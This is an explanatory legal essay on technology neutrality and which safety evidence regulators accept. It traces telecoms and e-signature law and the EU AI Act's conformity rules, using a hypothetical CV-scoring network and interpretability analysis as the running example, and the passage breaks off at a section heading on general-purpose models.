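# Technology neutrality in law and which safety evidence regulators can accept

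## What technology neutrality means and what counts as safety evidence

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should regulate functions and effects without favouring or penalising a particular technology. A neutral emissions rule for cars, for example, limits the pollutants a car may emit and lets the manufacturer choose the engine and the filter. The European Union has applied the principle for many years in its telecommunications, data protection and cybersecurity laws, and it is now a recurring topic in the debate on how to regulate artificial intelligence.

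For AI, the principle raises a practical problem about what counts as proof of safety. Suppose a company sells a system that reads chest X-rays, and the system scores well on every test. An engineer then examines the neural network and finds that part of it responds to a small mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of each image. When the engineer suppresses that response, the diagnosis changes, so the system may well fail at a hospital with a different scanner. Can a regulator use this finding? If the engineer had searched and found nothing of the kind, could the company offer the search as proof of safety? The engineer's method works on this sort of network, but a rival whose product runs on hand-written rules could not produce the same evidence. A regulator who has promised to treat technologies alike may therefore be wary of requesting or rewarding it.

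### Three meanings of neutrality

How far that wariness is justified depends on what the regulator promised. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, distinguish three things that people mean by the phrase. (They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, or CERRE, a think tank whose members include both regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input.)

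- Equal treatment of technologies. If two technologies do the same job, the law should treat them the same way. It describes the result and leaves firms free to choose the means. A lawyer could get to the same place from the general rule against discrimination, in a few more steps.
- Laws that last. A legislature cannot reopen a statute every six months, so its drafters should choose words that survive technical change.
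- No steering of innovation. The state should not pick winners. Firms bring different solutions to market and customers decide which survive.

In most cases all three meanings lead to the same drafting advice, which is to define things by function, state outcomes, and leave the detail to regulators and standards. They give different answers about evidence from inside a system. A rule that obliged every AI developer to submit an analysis of its network's internal computations would fail on equal treatment, because a developer of rule-based software has no network to analyse. If the statute named a technique from 2026, it would probably fail on durability too. A rule that merely allowed such an analysis would do much better on both, because no developer would lose the right to sell and the statute need not name any technique. It would be open to objection only under the third meaning, because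 if inspection makes approval cheaper, developers have a reason to build systems that engineers can inspect, though many regulators would consider that a benefit.

Meyers and colleagues do not treat any version of the principle as absolute. They accept treating technologies differently when there is an objective reason, for example when a technical criterion is a reasonable proxy for risk.

### The telecoms origin

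The principle entered EU law through the 2002 framework for telecommunications. Before then, the telephone network, cable and mobile each had separate rules (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015, *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*). Directive 2002/21 put all of them under one economic test, in which the national regulator defines a market, looks for a dominant firm and chooses a remedy. Under Recital 18 of the framework, regulators were to take "the utmost account" of the desirability of regulation that "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular type of technology (quoted in Whitley, *On technology neutral policies for e-identity*).

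Kamecke and Koerber (2008) argue that this formula serves two purposes. They take the words about imposing a technology as the fundamental rule, under which the state may influence how technologies fare in the market but may not itself choose among them. They add that determining whether a measure is neutral in this sense requires an economic analysis of its effects, not just a reading of its text.

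The early record supports them. Maxwell and Bourreau note that the single test, though neutral, had uneven results: regulators who applied it often ordered the owners of copper telephone lines to open them to competitors, but ordered nothing similar for other networks. The directive defined a communications *network* by its function, the conveyance of signals by electromagnetic means, and that definition covered new technologies as they appeared. Its definition of a communications *service* looked just as neutral, but the drafters had the ordinary telephone call in mind. When internet calling arrived, running on top of other companies' networks, some obligations on telephone operators did not apply to rivals offering much the same service. According to Meyers and colleagues, the mismatch was "a constant source of recrimination" until a new code removed it.

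### Why the term stays ambiguous

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that people who call for neutral regulation of information technology use the concept in "a number of divergent senses", and he asked whether neutrality is as desirable as is widely assumed. On his account, the wide agreement is partly agreement on the word rather than its meaning. A company that wants freedom from design rules and a legislator who wants a statute to last twenty years can both support neutrality and later find that they wanted different things.

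Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality mainly as advice to legislators, who should write laws that are abstract enough to outlast particular technologies but still give people enough certainty about what the law requires. He traces the difficulty to a trade-off between these aims, which better definitions would not remove. For example, a statutory duty to provide "adequate evidence of safety" would last for decades, but it would not help the X-ray company decide whether to pay for an analysis of its network. For Koops, the right level of abstraction depends on the rule's goal, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is for interpretation. His remedies include legislating at several levels, with concrete rules beneath an abstract one, and periodically reviewing the mix.

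Neutral drafting mostly moves the decision about which evidence counts from the legislator to somebody else. Marco Almada's doctoral thesis, *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, treats this transfer as the essence of technology-neutral regulation and looks for the gaps in competence and legitimacy that it creates. If he is right, a neutral statute will seldom settle which evidence counts, and the answer will instead depend on a standard, a guideline or an official's habits.

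Legislators may also try to be neutral and fail. In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, Birnhack (2012) found the EU's 1995 data protection directive more neutral than its age suggested. But he found that it still assumed personal data sits in a large database and moves in a line from collection to use to transfer. Such assumptions tend to become visible only when a new technology doesn't fit them, and he concludes that purely neutral legislation is largely a myth. Mireille Hildebrandt and Laura Tielemans argue in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law* (2013) that a neutral legal order sometimes needs technology-specific rules, because a particular design can threaten the substance of a human right. Recital 15 of the EU's current data protection regulation, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 15 Technology neutrality*, gives another reason for neutrality, warning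 that protection tied to particular techniques would invite circumvention.

### Performance, design and management

Safety rules take three main forms. For an electric kettle, a design requirement would specify how the manufacturer must build it, such as with a switch of a stated type that cuts the current when steam reaches it. A performance requirement would specify results and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve them. For example, the kettle must stop heating within a set number of seconds of boiling, and its handle must stay below a set temperature. A management-based requirement would oblige the manufacturer to work out how the kettle could hurt somebody, choose precautions, check that they work and keep records, without specifying the switch or the temperature.

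Neutrality in the sense of equal treatment favours performance requirements, and Maxwell and Bourreau set out the economic case for them. Design rules lock in the regulator's choice of technology, which may soon be out of date, and strong firms can lobby for the solution they sell. But performance rules can be harder for small firms, which can easily understand an order to install a certain part but may have to guess which part would achieve a stated result. Some regulators therefore publish examples of technologies that satisfy the rule, while still allowing others.

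Performance standards also burden the regulator, who has to check the result. For a kettle this takes a thermometer and a few minutes. Maxwell and Bourreau, drawing on work from 1980, warn that performance standards may be a poor choice where compliance is hard to verify and the danger is great, as with a nuclear power plant. Compliance is hard to verify when failures are rare, because the tests need so many trials. Suppose a rule allows at most one dangerous error in a million uses. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a single error, on cases that fairly represent real use. For many systems nobody can assemble that many. A performance requirement can therefore be neutral and still leave the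 regulator without enough proof, which makes evidence about how the product works inside more attractive.

### Behavioural and architecture-specific evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from observing how a system responds to inputs. It includes test scores, records from use in the field and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. This evidence is especially useful to a neutral regulator because the same test can be used on different technologies. For example, one can show the same thousand X-rays to a neural network, a rule-based program and a radiologist, and compare their answers. Its weakness is that it covers only the inputs somebody tried and whatever one can safely infer from them.

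Architecture-specific evidence comes from methods that depend on a system's internal structure, so it may not carry over to other kinds of system. An auditor can read a small decision tree line by line and see every path to a refusal, but nobody can read a network with billions of numerical weights that way. Some of these methods work on nearly any neural network, while others work on one family of networks and have to be rebuilt for the next.

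Mechanistic interpretability is the kind at issue here. A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers, called activations, through many layers, and its weights determine what each layer does to them. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as the scanner mark in the X-ray example. They trace how later layers use the pattern, and use this to explain the network's behaviour. They then test the explanation by suppressing or strengthening the pattern while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Without this intervention they would have only a correlation, because a network can carry information that it never uses. How far to trust such explanations is a separate, empirical question.

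White-box access means access to a model's weights, activations and gradients as well as its outputs. An auditor might use it only to search more effectively for inputs that make the system fail. A failing input found this way is still behavioural evidence, and anyone can confirm it by running the system.

The engineer's discovery can be converted in the same way. Having found that the model responds to the scanner mark, the engineer can paste the mark onto images from other hospitals and show that the diagnosis flips. A regulator can act on that demonstration without knowing anything about neural networks or trusting the method that led to the discovery. A reassuring result can't be converted this way. If the engineer looks for dangerous shortcuts and finds none, there is no image to show, and the value of the search depends entirely on how well the method finds shortcuts that exist. So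 regulators can often use evidence of a problem inside a model with little difficulty, but the hard legal question is how to treat a search that found none.

### Neutral about building, neutral about proof

People who discuss that question often merge two others: whether the law is neutral about how a developer builds a product, and whether it is neutral about how the developer proves the product safe. The law can be neutral about one and not the other. For example, a regulator could allow any kettle mechanism but recognise only one laboratory's test, or it could require a certain switch but accept any reasonable proof that the switch is there.

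Electronic signatures are a good test case because legislators had to decide both which signing methods to allow and what would prove who had signed. Utah went first in February 1995, with a statute that Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* described as the first comprehensive one of its kind anywhere. The legislature based it on public-key cryptography, in which a signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that secret key and that the document has not changed since. A certification authority vouches that the public key belongs to the person named.

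The statute's most striking advantages for digital signatures were in its rules on proof. According to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*, written while the Act was in force, a court had to presume that the key's owner had signed. The document carried the same evidentiary weight as a notarised one, and anyone disputing it needed "clear and convincing evidence". By contrast, someone who disputes a paper signature can overcome the presumption in its favour simply by denying it. Users of other electronic methods got none of these advantages. Makers of biometric systems complained that the law enshrined a single technology and would discourage later ones, and they pointed out that a handful of companies owned its patents. Critics also worried that victims of stolen keys would face a heavy burden in court.

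Congress took the opposite course in 2000 with the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. The Act sets a general federal rule favouring electronic signatures, which states may replace by adopting a uniform model law or specifying alternative procedures. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, those alternative procedures must not "require, or accord greater legal status or effect to" a specific technology or technical specification. States are exempt from this condition when they act as buyers, so a state agency may insist on one technology in its own procurement. A parallel section of Title 15 sets a similar limit on regulations and guidance from federal agencies. The phrase "greater legal status or effect" is important here because Congress saw that a state could favour a technology without requiring anyone to use it, by making it easier to use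 as proof.

Utah adopted the uniform model law the same year and had both regimes until 2006, when the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed the older one. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two reasons for the repeal: the Act conflicted with the neutral laws of 2000, and the technology had not been widely adopted in the state. The second reason is a reason to be careful about drawing simple conclusions about lock-in, because Utah gave one method a large legal advantage for a decade and people still did not take it up.

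The law that survived is more useful to the X-ray company than either side of that quarrel. Under the text in Justia's *2012 Utah Code* (2012), a party may show who signed "in any manner, including a showing of the efficacy of any security procedure". This rule is neutral about the method of proof, so it allows technology-specific evidence. A party who relied on cryptographic keys may call a cryptographer to explain why forgery was infeasible, and a party who relied on another method may bring evidence suited to it. Neither has to show that the same evidence would be available for every kind of signature. A regulator who rejected an analysis of a neural network because no such analysis is possible for rule-based software would be applying a much stricter idea of neutrality, and would be discarding true information about one product in order to be fair to another.

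The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) takes a middle position. Under it, a court may not refuse a signature as evidence solely because it is electronic or falls short of the highest tier. An "advanced" signature must meet functional requirements, including identifying the signer and revealing any later change to the document. A "qualified" signature must also use a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Legislators tied that legal effect to a level of assurance without naming a cryptographic method. Birnhack might reply that "certificate" and "signature creation data" are the vocabulary of public-key systems, and that a quite different technology would be hard to fit into those terms.

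The comparison is limited because a court with a disputed signature has to settle one past fact, while a safety regulator has to predict how a system will behave in conditions nobody has yet seen. The court also has the help of mathematics that people have tried to break for decades.

### Four things a regulator can do with evidence

The signature laws also show that "using" evidence covers several different acts.

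- Require it. Without this evidence there is no approval. E-SIGN forbids states to do this for a particular signature technology when they write their own rules.
- Accept it. The regulator will read the evidence and promises nothing about the outcome. The EU gives every electronic signature at least this much.
- Give it weight. The evidence shifts the decision by some amount, which may be fixed in advance, as when Utah put digital signatures on a level with notarised documents, or left to judgment in each case.
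- Treat it as sufficient. Whoever supplies the evidence need prove nothing more on that point. A qualified signature in the EU settles whether the document has the effect of a signed paper.

Technology neutrality is strongest as an objection to requiring architecture-specific evidence, because such a requirement can keep a safe product off the market just because its internals suit a different method. It is a very weak objection to accepting such evidence. How much weight the evidence should get depends mostly on its reliability. A regulator who gives an interpretability analysis more weight than its reliability justifies makes a scientific mistake, whatever the law says on neutrality.

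Treating one kind of evidence as sufficient needs more care, because in practice it can become a requirement. If the other routes are formally open but slow or uncertain in outcome, firms will treat the one sure route as compulsory, and investors and insurers may do the same. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) calls for guidance that works as "a genuine safe harbour" and does not become a set of de facto mandatory rules. A regulator who announced that an analysis of the network would settle whether it relied on scanner marks would therefore need to offer the rule-based rival a route of comparable cost, perhaps a trial on images from many hospitals.

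Interpretability evidence can also be at a disadvantage even when no one excludes it. A regulator might openly accept every kind of evidence but treat only test scores as sufficient for approval. The X-ray company could submit its engineer's analysis but would still have to run all the tests, so it would have little commercial reason to pay for the analysis.

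## How the EU AI Act turns general duties into accepted proof for high-risk systems

The European Union's main statute on artificial intelligence is *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act. Its heaviest product duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or performs a safety function in a lift. A company that sells such a system takes five steps to get from the statute to accepted proof. It checks whether the Act's definition covers its product, reads the general duties, looks for a technical standard that spells them out, carries out a conformity assessment, and keeps a technical file with the evidence. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed several of these steps in July 2026.

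Suppose a company sells a neural network that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and employers interview the people with the highest scores. As evidence about sex discrimination, the company has test results that compare how the system treats women and men, and an analysis of the network's internals which suggests that the system does not use an applicant's sex. The Act allows both kinds of evidence, but the test results fit its requirements much more easily.

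### Which systems the definition covers

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had listed techniques in an annex, including machine learning and statistical methods. Legislators dropped the list, and the final definition names no technique.

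The Act's definition of an AI system still makes one distinction based on how a system works. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The definition therefore covers a network that learned from past hiring decisions, and also an expert system that draws conclusions from encoded knowledge. It does not cover a recruiter's own filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence, even if the filter treats women worse than the network does. The law treats the network and the filter differently although they do the same job. A defender could say that anybody can read a hand-written filter and see what it does, which is at least an objective reason for the distinction.

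The evidence at this step is a description of how the system works. The company judges it first, and an authority may disagree later. Simple statistical scoring formulas are difficult to judge.

Whether a covered system is high-risk depends mostly on what people use it for. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, including recruitment. A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) can avoid the high-risk classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as a CV scorer does.

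### What the general duties require

Articles 8 to 15 require the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, ensure it keeps logs, inform the organisations that use it, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these articles sets a minimum score that a system must reach. Article 15, for example, requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use but doesn't specify how accurate it must be.

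The duties are mostly the same for every technique, but those in Article 10, on data, depend on whether the provider trains a model. A provider that does must meet quality criteria for its training, validation and testing data, and must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. If the provider does not train a model, the criteria apply only to the testing data.

How much the duties demand depends partly on Article 8, which requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act does not define this phrase. The phrase probably does not oblige the CV company to use a method that a few research laboratories tried last year, because few people outside those laboratories would acknowledge it as state of the art. If the method became routine among developers, an authority could start to expect it without any change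 in the statute. Nobody is responsible for announcing when that has happened, so in practice people look to technical standards.

Article 9 is the most important clause for evidence. The provider must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider chooses the thresholds itself, but it must do so before it sees the results, which makes it harder to pick flattering ones. The article doesn't specify what a metric must measure, so an engineer could write down beforehand that suppressing a certain pattern inside the network should change fewer than 1 per cent of interview decisions, and then run the experiment. An open-ended search of the network with no stated threshold would be much harder to present as a test under this article.

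Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This is narrower than a requirement for interpretable models, which people sometimes read into Articles 13 and 14. An employer who sees a score of 71 needs to know what it means, how often such scores are wrong, and for which applicants they are less reliable. The company can tell the employer this without examining the model's weights. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a system without that ability can still comply.

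Article 14 has a similar limit. The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods. The company has a reason to supply a good tool if one exists, but no duty to invent one. Even a detailed map of the network's computations might not help meet this requirement if a recruiter couldn't use it.

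### Why voluntary standards matter most

The CV company knows that it must achieve appropriate accuracy, search for bias and test against suitable thresholds, but not what an official would accept as appropriate or suitable. EU product law has dealt with this problem since 1985 by keeping "essential requirements" in legislation and leaving the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission requests, usually from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

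Harmonised standards are voluntary. But once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, Article 40 gives a system that conforms to the standard a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. An authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that the system breaks the law.

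A provider that does not follow the standard has to describe its solutions in detail without knowing whether they will be accepted. It may face more uncertainty than a rival that did follow the standard, even if its own evidence is better. In the terms of the signature laws, conformity with the standard is nearly sufficient, while other evidence is only acceptable.

Under Article 41, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or produce a standard that does too little to protect fundamental rights. It may do so only if it has no suitable standard to cite and expects none within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are also more binding than standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

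The EU's Court of Justice has explained the legal status of harmonised standards in two judgments. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed stone containing pyrite, and the building it put up cracked. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once its reference is in the Official Journal, so the Court may interpret it. It accepted that a manufacturer can prove compliance by other means, but did not think this removed the standard's legal effects. It also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding under ordinary sales law whether the stone was fit for use. By analogy, a rejected applicant could probably still sue for sex discrimination even if the CV system conformed to every AI standard.

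In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of several standards, mostly on toy safety, which the public normally has to buy. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards had legal effects and formed part of EU law. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the Commission interpreted the right of access as covering only standards already cited in the Official Journal, and not drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Members of the public can comment on a draft during a formal enquiry, but they cannot see how the committee developed it.

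### Where the standards stand in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally requested standards in 2023 and replaced that request with a revised one in 2025. The timeline in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) shows that the committee missed its April 2025 deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took the unusual step of shortening their procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a delayed draft can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at the enquiry stage, and the committee will deal with the remaining comments in the next version.

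CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286, on quality management systems, as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published the necessary decision.

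EN 18286 deals with the provider's organisation. According to the British standards body BSI, its subjects include data management, risk management, testing and validation, technical documentation, and monitoring after sale. The proof it requires is mainly documentary, such as a procedure, a named person responsible, and records showing that staff followed it. The CV company can use the standard to show that it has a sound process for testing for bias, but not that a particular gap between women and men is small enough.

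The standards that might answer that second question are not ready. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development in July 2026. The drafts included standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, datasets, bias, and the accuracy of computer vision. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027 for the logging draft, which the Commission would then still have to review and cite.

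The Commission's review criteria indicate what proof these standards will have to require. In the same reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described a checklist under which a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

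A fixed set of test CVs with a stated metric can easily meet these criteria. An analysis of a network's internals would have to meet them too, so two laboratories following the same written procedure on the same model would need to reach the same result. If the result depends on which patterns an experienced researcher finds interesting, the method is unlikely to enter a harmonised standard, whatever its scientific value.

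International standards bodies have already published more specific documents on particular architectures. The Luxembourg data sheet lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks and a 2025 technical specification on explainability and interpretability. The CV company may use these documents and name them in its file, but this does not give it a presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited them under the AI Act.

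### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, when most of the standards did not exist. In the Digital Omnibus the European Union gave the late standards, and the slow appointment of national authorities, as the reasons for a delay. The main dates are now these:

- 27 July 2026: the Omnibus entered into force.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III. Employment is among them, as the National Law Review notes.
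- 2 August 2028: the duties start for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.
- 2 August 2030: providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply even if the systems were on the market before the duties began.

The duties don't apply to a system already on the market for private customers until its design changes significantly. If our CV company starts selling before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it may never have to assemble the file. This is a large gap because firms tend to keep such software for years, although a company that regularly retrains its model will find it hard to argue that the design has stayed the same.

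The Omnibus also changed the rules on evidence by adding Article 4a, which sets the conditions under which companies may process specially protected personal data to detect and correct bias. It extends that permission beyond providers of high-risk systems. Data protection law does not specially protect data about a person's sex, so the CV company never needed this permission to compare women and men. It would need permission to compare ethnic groups, or people with and without a disability. The company must first show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Other parties must not have access to the protected data, which makes it harder for an independent laboratory to repeat the test.

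Smaller companies may now present the technical file in a simplified form. The Commission must also request standards that help a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and a product law together.

One amendment outside the high-risk rules mentions a system's internals directly. It bans systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, including some that nobody built for that purpose. The ban covers such a system if, among other things, its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make these images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. So legislators who favour neutral drafting were willing to consider a system's architecture.

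### Who assesses conformity, and who may look inside

For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, Article 43 prescribes self-assessment, so no outsider has to read the evidence before the system goes into use. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical file against the requirements, and checks that its development process matches the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

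Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that an EU state designates to assess products. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards to its biometric system may choose to assess the system itself. If no harmonised standard exists, or the provider has applied it only in part, the provider must use a notified body.

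Manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law, as later sections describe for medical devices. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. After the Omnibus, it may do so only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system itself.

Annex VII sets the order in which a notified body examines evidence. The body first reads the technical documentation and may examine the training and testing data. It can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests of its own. Mechanistic interpretability needs access to the trained model and its parameters. The body may get that access only on a reasoned request, when it is necessary and the body has exhausted all other reasonable means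 and found them insufficient.

A similar rule applies to the market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. They can obtain documentation and data sets, but under Article 74(13) they may see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted testing and other checks, or found them insufficient. The clause does not mention a neural network's weights, which contain what the network learned. The source code describes the network's layers and how the developers trained it, so an official who saw only the code could learn very little about how the network treats women.

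These limits protect trade secrets, and they apply to access that an outsider can compel. A provider can still examine its own model as closely as it likes and volunteer the results. But the order of access suggests that the drafters expected documents and tests to settle most cases and treated examining the model's internals as a last resort.

The Omnibus loosened this order somewhat for one group of systems. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces parts of the Act, now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It may order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and may appoint outside experts. The clause does not repeat the condition that other means must fail first. That condition still applies to source code, because the AI Office may not use a general power to avoid the limits on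 a specific one. If the CV company belonged to the group that built its underlying language model, the AI Office could ask it to explain the network. A national authority dealing with an independent CV company has no equally explicit power.

Assessors also have to know the technology they assess. A new annex divides the competence of notified bodies into technology-specific codes. One code covers symbolic AI and expert systems, several cover machine learning on different kinds of data, one covers generative AI, and another covers emerging technologies such as AI agents. The product duties remain technology-neutral, but the authorities appoint assessors partly for their expertise in particular techniques. This seems sensible, since an expert on rule-based systems may miss flaws in the evaluation of a neural network.

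### The CV company's two pieces of evidence

Annex IV requires the technical file to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the developers designed the system to optimise, and how relevant its parameters are. The file must also include the test procedures, the metrics, the measures of potentially discriminatory impact, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. It must also cover the system's accuracy for particular groups of people.

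To meet the requirement on general logic, the company could use interpretability, but it could also just write a page explaining that a network of a certain type predicts recruiters' ratings from the text of a CV. That page would describe what the engineers designed but not what the network learned, and the annex does not clearly require the latter.

Suppose the company tests its system on 10,000 past applications, half of them from women, and finds that 18 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men score high enough for an interview. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.5 points. The company had set the largest acceptable gap at 4 points before the test, so the system passes.

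For the internal analysis, the engineers find a pattern of activations that tracks the applicant's sex, which the network can infer from names or sports clubs. When they suppress the pattern, the interview decision changes for only 0.3 per cent of applicants. They conclude that the network represents the applicant's sex but hardly uses it to decide whom to interview.

| Part of the technical file | Test results by sex | Internal analysis |
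|---|---|---|
| Design logic (point 2(b)) | Little to add | What the network appears to rely on |
| Testing (point 2(g)) | Metrics, discriminatory impact, signed reports | Fits if the engineers fixed a metric and threshold beforehand |
| Performance for groups (point 3) | Interview rates and accuracy for women and men | No direct place |
| Choice of metrics (point 4) | Why a gap in interview rates is a suitable measure | Little to add |
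| Risk management (point 5) | Whether a measure against bias worked | Why the company chose that measure |

The test results can establish that the gap was probably below 4 points for applicants like those in the sample, but not why there was a gap or what will happen when an employer uses the system to hire welders and most of the applicants are men. The company would also have to give employers the relevant figures in the instructions for use.

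The internal analysis supports only the narrower claim that the network does not rely much on this one representation of sex. Even if the method is entirely reliable, which a later section examines, this does not rule out discrimination. EU equality law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without good justification. A network that marks down career breaks could do this without representing anyone's sex, which the test would detect but the internal analysis would not.

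The analysis would do better in some cases. Suppose the network marks applicants down for having a woman's name but rewards a qualification that more women hold. The two effects could cancel out, so that women and men get interviews at the same rate even though the system penalises each woman for her sex. A comparison of interview rates would miss that penalty. Suppressing the pattern for sex would change many decisions and expose the problem. The engineers could then confirm it with an ordinary test, by swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs.

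Given the company's actual results, the analysis is most useful for risk management. If the 2-point gap remains after the engineers suppress the pattern for sex, they should look for its cause elsewhere, perhaps in career breaks. That finding helps the company choose a remedy, which is one of the purposes Article 9 gives for testing.

Under self-assessment, the company decides whether this evidence is enough. Neither the test results nor the analysis carries a presumption of conformity, because the bias standard is still a draft. If a market surveillance authority later asks for the file, it can check the test results by running the system on other CVs, but to check the analysis it would need the weights and someone who knows the method. An equality body investigating a complaint may get the file through that authority, and will also find the test results easier to check than the analysis.

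The test results will become stronger evidence of compliance if the Commission cites a bias standard and the company follows it. The internal analysis will not become stronger evidence unless the standard provides for its use.

### Who decides how much bias is too much

The weak point in the company's case is the 4-point threshold, which it made up. A standard could supply a better one, but the choice would not be purely technical. Suppose 30 per cent of the men who apply for a job meet its stated requirements, and 20 per cent of the women. A system that made no mistakes would recommend those shares of each group. To recommend equal shares, it would have to reject some qualified men or accept some unqualified women. The accurate system would therefore be biased under a standard that measures bias by interview rates, but not under one that measures it by errors. Which standard is right depends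 on what one thinks fairness requires and on whether the job's stated requirements were fair.

Critics object that a private committee should not settle such questions. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, examine the use of standards where fundamental rights are at stake, and still see an important role for them in encouraging good practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public cannot find out which interests the experts represent.

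The European Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, and that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. But that figure comes from a questionnaire that one of the committee's own task groups ran, and the Commission says it has no official statistics on the experts' affiliations.

Its better argument is that public authorities make the final decision on standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard. If the Commission does cite it, the European Parliament or any member state can formally object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission can also replace a failed standard with common specifications.

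Some evidence suggests that the Commission uses this control. It refused to accept the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management duty because the standard had a different idea of risk and different objectives. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. The Ombudsman also suggested ways to make the process more open.

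A determined member state might use the objection procedure to challenge a bias standard, but the procedure is poorly suited to precise changes.

The Commission says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content, so it can reject a standard that measures bias poorly but cannot correct the measure. In February 2026 it had no plans to write common specifications instead. The duties for recruitment systems are due to apply in December 2027, so refusing a late standard would leave companies with no accepted way to show compliance. That gives the Commission a strong reason to cite a standard it has doubts about.

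The committee could also avoid the controversy by setting no threshold and requiring each provider to choose and justify its own. The CV company would then make the value choice instead of the standards body, even though it has a commercial interest in the answer and assesses its own conformity.

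## How the EU judges evidence about general-purpose AI models

The company with the CV scorer may not have trained its own network. Many firms buy access to a large language model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google and build their product on it. The AI Act has separate rules for these underlying models, and the European Commission enforces them itself through its AI Office. These rules leave more room for evidence from inside a network than the rules for high-risk systems do.

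### Why models got their own rules

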